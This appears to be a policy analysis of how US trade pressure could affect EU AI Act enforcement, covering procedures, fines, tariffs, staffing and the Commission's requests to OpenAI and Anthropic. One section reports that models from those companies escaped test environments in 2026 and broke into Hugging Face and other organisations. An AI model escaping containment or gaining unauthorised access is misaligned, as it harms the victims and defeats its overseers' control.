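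Kelemen and Pavone also tested the Commission's claim that it was concentrating on the most important breaches. If it had been, the court should have assigned a larger share of the cases to its bigger panels of judges, which hear the most significant disputes, but that share did not grow. The Commission's success rate in court also stayed at about 90%, which they take as a sign that the Commission was not just choosing the cases it was most likely to win. The second test is less convincing, because a rate that high had little room to rise.

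Other scholars explain the decline differently. Hofmann argues the Commission encouraged people and companies to enforce EU law through national courts. Kelemen and Pavone reply that private lawsuits and the Commission's own cases had risen together for decades, so one did not replace the other. Supporters of EU Pilot say it resolved accidental breaches without litigation. The interviews support this in some cases, but they also include complaints that governments simply denied breaking the law and the Commission accepted their answers.

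*The Watchdog is Still Watching* (Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli, 2022) objects that the statistics miss a constant flow of meetings, letters and informal inspections. It also notes that new cases rose by 13% in 2020, though this does little to reverse a fall of two-thirds. Condinanzi coordinated the Italian government's responses to such cases, so he knew this informal pressure at first hand, although he also represented one of the governments under investigation. If the objection is right, enforcement may have fallen less than the number of formal cases.

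Several of the harshest accounts in the interviews come from lawyers and officials who lost influence under Barroso's reforms and had reason to resent them. But supporters of the reforms also described them as a way to improve relations with governments, so the evidence for a political motive does not come only from critics.

The study applies only partly to American companies. National governments vote on the laws that the Commission proposes, so the Commission regularly needed their goodwill. The United States has no vote, and its influence depends on tariffs and other threats that hurt European exporters, whose governments may then press the Commission to enforce cautiously.

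Barroso's Commission also relaxed enforcement for every member state, so no government could accuse it of favouring another. Relaxing enforcement only for American companies would favour them and give their European competitors a reason to complain. If the Commission instead became more lenient towards every company, it would weaken its own laws far beyond the dispute with Washington.

Publicity is another difference. Some members of the European Parliament admitted to Kelemen and Pavone that most of their colleagues found cases against governments boring, and EU Pilot kept the details secret. Cases against Google and X make headlines, and publishers, app developers and politicians follow them closely. Journalists reported the blocked Google decision the same day.

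The most relevant finding may be the effect on officials' willingness to prepare cases. In cases against companies, as in those against member states, specialist staff investigate and political leaders approve the result. If leaders block enough decisions, staff may stop proposing them, and the number of completed fines would reflect this only years later. There was little sign of this at the end of 2025. In the month before it fined X, the Commission opened investigations into Meta's rules for AI providers on WhatsApp, Google's ranking of news publishers, and Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

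## How pressure could affect decisions to evaluate, order changes or fine

American pressure could affect an enforcement case long before the Commission calculates a fine. By early December 2026, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. It is not known to have used its new powers to evaluate a model or order a provider to make changes, and it had not opened any proceedings.

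### The steps from a question to a fine

| Step | Who decides | Main legal condition | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | AI Office officials | None | Usually nothing |
| Request for information | The Commission, in practice through the AI Office | The request must state its purpose and a deadline | Whatever the Commission or the company discloses |
| Evaluation | The AI Office, after consulting member states' representatives | The Office lacks information or is investigating a systemic risk | Whatever the Commission or the company discloses |
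| Binding commitments | The Commission | The provider must offer them | Probably an announcement |
| Ordered measures | The Commission | An order to reduce a systemic risk needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | A withdrawal would be obvious, but a smaller change might not be |
| Fine | The Commission, normally all 27 commissioners together | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the provider to reply | Almost certainly an announcement |

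The European Commission does not have to follow this sequence. Under the procedural rules it adopted in July 2026, it can request information, evaluate a model and order changes without opening formal proceedings. It needs to open them only if it is considering a fine. The rules set no deadline for opening or finishing a case, whereas the DMA has a 12-month target. The rules also do not require the Commission to announce that it has opened a case.

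Pressure is least likely to stop a request for information. Officials can prepare one without a debate among commissioners, and answering it costs the company little beyond staff time and legal fees. A company that ignores a request receives a second one before it risks a fine, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine for not answering at 1% of turnover, but the usual 3% ceiling applies to providers of general-purpose models.

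An official worried about US pressure could still ask a provider fewer questions or give it more time. The procedural rules allow extensions when the provider gives good reasons, and the Commission does not have to publish the questions or the extensions.

The AI Act also provides for a "structured dialogue", a more formal version of the talks the AI Office already holds with companies. The Office can invite a provider to one before requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a change. A case could probably stall most easily at this stage, because a provider that keeps making small improvements gives officials a good reason to keep talking. The Commission's confidential talks with member states under EU Pilot had the same weakness.

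An evaluation is more intrusive and involves more people. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Governments that fear tariffs on their exporters would learn of the plan and could argue against it but not veto it. The Commission then specifies what access it wants and by when. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

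If the Commission uses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object that an expert is not independent. Such an objection might be valid, because many specialists in testing these models have worked with the companies that develop them. It could also delay the evaluation by weeks. Getting a US export licence, if the US government required one, could take much longer.

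Companies tried to shape these procedures before the Commission adopted them. In April 2026, CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) called for stronger rights of defence, better protection for model security and more legal certainty. These requests are reasonable, because companies may have to hand over their most valuable property, but each extra safeguard gives a company another point at which to contest a case.

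Binding commitments are the most likely compromise. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. The company avoids a fine and can tell Washington that it acted voluntarily. OpenAI, at least, has presented itself as cooperative. In August its regional head of policy, Tom Duff Gordon, promised to keep "working together" with the Commission, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

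Such a settlement could be the best outcome for the public, because a company that secures its test environments within months does more good than one that pays a fine years later. It could also let the Commission drop a difficult case in exchange for promises to do what the company had already planned. Outsiders would need to read the commitments to tell which had happened, and the published version might omit the technical details. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information.

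Ordering a company to withdraw a model would provoke much more opposition, in both Washington and Europe, than ordering it to improve cybersecurity or testing. European companies that had built products on the model would have to replace it, and many would complain to their own governments. The Commission would hesitate to order a withdrawal even if no American official mentioned tariffs. The latter order would leave these companies unaffected, so it would be easier to defend in Europe.

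Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider's outside lawyers can examine the evidence. The decision then normally goes to all the commissioners, including those responsible for trade and for industries that export to the United States. They can decide by simple majority but prefer consensus, so one commissioner's objection can delay a decision, as Šefčovič's did in the Google case.

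### Quiet steps and slow ones

Trump and USTR have mostly reacted to announced fines. A letter asking how a company secures its servers includes no large fine for them to condemn and does not take an American product off the market. The company could complain to USTR, but that would draw attention to whatever had worried the Commission and annoy a regulator that will be making decisions for years. The Commission may therefore continue to request information and carry out evaluations during a trade dispute that would delay a fine.

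If the AI Office accepted a weak answer or abandoned an evaluation because of a trade threat, secrecy would probably also keep members of the European Parliament from finding out in time to object. Regular requests for information would not prove that enforcement had withstood pressure, because they are useful only if officials act on the answers.

The law makes it easy for the Commission to delay deciding on a fine. It has five years from the end of a breach to impose one, and the five years start again whenever it requests information, demands access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. The total cannot normally exceed ten years. For a breach that ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission could keep its power to fine until September 2036, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

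Regulators have good reasons to move slowly on the first cases under a new law, since the courts might annul a hasty decision and an early defeat would encourage other companies to resist. But a commissioner who wanted to avoid a tariff could give the same reasons. If officials slowed an AI case at the structured dialogue stage, there would be no finished decision to leak, unlike in the Google advertising case.

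### A $50 billion provider and a one-point tariff

A simple calculation shows why a tariff threat might affect whether the Commission imposes a fine. Suppose a provider has worldwide turnover of $50 billion, and the United States imports $600 billion of goods from the EU each year, roughly the 2024 figure. Suppose also that the Commission fines the provider, Trump responds by adding one percentage point to the tariff on EU goods, and the amount of trade stays the same.

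| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | 3% of $50 billion | $1.5 billion, once |
| Fine at the highest rate in the DMA cases so far | 0.15% of $50 billion | $75 million, once |
| Extra duty on all EU goods | 1% of $600 billion | $6 billion a year |
| Extra duty on a quarter of EU goods | 1% of $150 billion | $1.5 billion a year |

One year of the broad tariff would raise four times as much as the maximum fine, and 80 times as much as a fine at the DMA rate. Section 301 measures can last four years or more, so the gap could grow.

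The fine and the tariff would fall on different people. The provider's shareholders would bear most of the fine, and the money would go into the EU budget, slightly reducing what member states have to contribute. American importers would pay the tariff to the US Treasury, but they could raise prices for American customers or press European suppliers for discounts. Economists who studied Trump's 2018 tariffs generally found that American buyers bore most of the cost.

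Europe's loss would therefore differ from the $6 billion in duty. If European exporters absorbed a fifth of the tariff by cutting prices, they would lose $1.2 billion a year, less than the maximum fine. They would also lose some sales, which this figure excludes. A tariff large enough to cut trade sharply could hurt Europe badly while raising little duty.

The comparison also leaves out the fine's purpose of making dangerous security failures less likely, and nobody has put a credible price on that. Trump might not carry out his threat, or he might raise tariffs for other reasons, as USTR proposed to do in November over manufacturing capacity. A commissioner would therefore need to estimate how much of any tariff the EU could avoid by dropping the fine, which is close to guesswork.

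Political influence may matter more than total costs and benefits. Carmakers and wine producers would know what a tariff cost them, and they have trade associations and national governments to speak for them. Far more people benefit from safer AI models, but few would notice that a particular fine had made them safer. A tariff threat could therefore influence Brussels even if Americans paid most of the tariff.

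### What pushes the Commission to act

The scientific panel can make it harder for the Commission to justify inaction. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel to send an alert with only a simple majority of its members, and to ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The Commission could ignore an alert, but its officials would then have to explain that decision if the model later caused harm.

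The panel has already met to discuss the subject of the likely first cases. On 9 October 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Most members are academics who serve in a personal capacity, so they have less reason than commissioners to worry about tariffs. But they have signed confidentiality declarations, which limit how far they can appeal to the public if the Commission does nothing.

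The AI Office has also made it easier to report problems. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. If a complaint from one of those companies leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the company's views before closing them. That right does not help companies whose complaints never lead to proceedings, and many companies would hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

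The European Parliament can question commissioners in public, and a question about advanced models prompted Virkkunen to disclose how many people work on AI safety. Parliament can also dismiss the entire Commission by a two-thirds majority, but that is too drastic a response to one delayed fine. Parliament's influence comes mainly from publicity, so it is weakest over the steps the Commission takes in private.

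Courts restrain excessive enforcement more than weak enforcement. A provider can ask them to cancel or reduce a fine, but nobody can challenge the absence of a fine as easily. EU law allows lawsuits over an institution's failure to act, but the claimant must normally show that the institution had a duty to act. That would be difficult because the AI Act lets the Commission choose whether to evaluate, order changes or fine. Judges could still help the Commission resist pressure, because it must give legal reasons for its decisions and a tariff threat is not a valid reason for reducing a fine.

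Public alarm may be stronger than any of these formal checks. Borak (2026) notes in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had led to calls for tougher safeguards. If a model disabled a European hospital's computers, a commissioner would find it very hard to argue for waiting until a trade negotiation ended. But alarm fades, and by the time an investigation reaches a decision on a fine, few people may remember the incident that prompted it.

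### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

The AI Office may act slowly simply because it is small. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about three for each of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives a similar figure for all Office staff working on AI safety.

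A shortage of staff would explain slow evaluations better than political pressure would. Testing a leading model requires engineers whom the developers also want to hire, usually at much higher salaries. The unit's 36 people must also read technical documents from many companies, talk with those companies and respond to incidents. They could not conduct a dozen thorough evaluations at once, even if the Commission were determined to confront Washington.

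A staff shortage explains other kinds of inaction less well. Even with limited staff, the AI Office sent requests to more than 30 companies within a month of gaining its powers. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including members of the scientific panel, who need no further selection procedure. If officials finished an investigation and the commissioners then waited months to approve a fine, a lack of engineers would not convincingly explain the delay.

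The two explanations can overlap, because the Commission's leaders influence how many people the Office employs. Leaders who wanted to avoid conflict with Washington could keep it small without blocking a case. There is no evidence that they have done so, and public bodies often struggle to recruit AI specialists. A staff shortage should slow cases against European and Chinese developers as much as those against American ones. But there are so few developers outside the United States that it could take years to find enough cases to compare.

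### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's gained access to three organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes the OpenAI case as the first reported unexpected cyber operation by an autonomous AI agent. The case became public days before the Commission's powers took effect.

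The Commission sent its first formal requests before October, when the press named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protected those models from theft, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. She said others received no such questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

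Many of the August requests were about copyright rather than the incidents. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules, after some had failed to publish a summary of their training data or to answer informal questions. Borak reports that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, which makes it hard to portray this first round as a campaign against American companies.

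The Commission did not say at the time whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Virkkunen as saying the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she again mentioned requests without naming the recipients, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named the two companies that day.

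It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a second set of requests in October or whether the press had only just learned about the first. The three subjects Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those she described in August. But Stanciuc dates the requests to October and says they sought details of the breaches and of any victims in the EU, which sounds more like a new and more specific round. Constantin reports that Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape from.

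If the Commission accuses the companies of breaking the law, they will probably rely on the AI Act's research exemption, as some lawyers already have. The Commission could answer that the companies broke the law by taking inadequate precautions, and that the escape was only evidence of this.

Two limits on the exemption could help the Commission. It covers only activity before a model goes on the market, so it matters whether each company was already selling the model it was testing. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests customers may already have been using it. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so a court might not apply it to a model that got out by accident.

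*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned a year earlier that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work. It examines separate exceptions for scientific research, product-oriented research and open-source models. These exceptions were not written for cases where a model escapes, so the lawyers' doubts are reasonable regardless of the politics.

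Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, which suggests that the company considered the Act relevant. But a cautious company might do that without accepting that the Act applied. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did in July, because the article on fines did not apply until 2 August. The Commission would then have to show that inadequate precautions continued after that date.

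These legal uncertainties would give the Commission a defensible reason to drop the cases, accept commitments or proceed slowly, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether Washington had influenced the decision. Pursuing the cases despite both the legal doubts and the trade dispute would be better evidence of the Commission's independence than a fine in a straightforward case.

A Bloomberg report of 4 December, summarised by Stanciuc, said the Commission could open its formal investigations in December or January. No official or journalist is known to have linked the timing of the requests or the planned investigations to American pressure.

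Judging by the dates, pressure does not appear to have stopped the cases so far. The Commission sent its first requests a month after Trump announced a trade investigation into its fines, and it was reportedly preparing to go further nine days after USTR proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. Moving the decision to January would bring it closer to USTR's 25 January 2027 hearing on that tariff. Bloomberg's sources had already said the decision could come in January, and officials still had replies to read, so the delay would not necessarily be a concession, though critics might call it one.

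The Commission would commit itself to very little by opening proceedings, because it can close them without a fine. The DMA cases against Apple and Meta took 13 months from opening to fine, and the DSA case against X took two years. At those speeds, an investigation opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine between February 2028 and January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.
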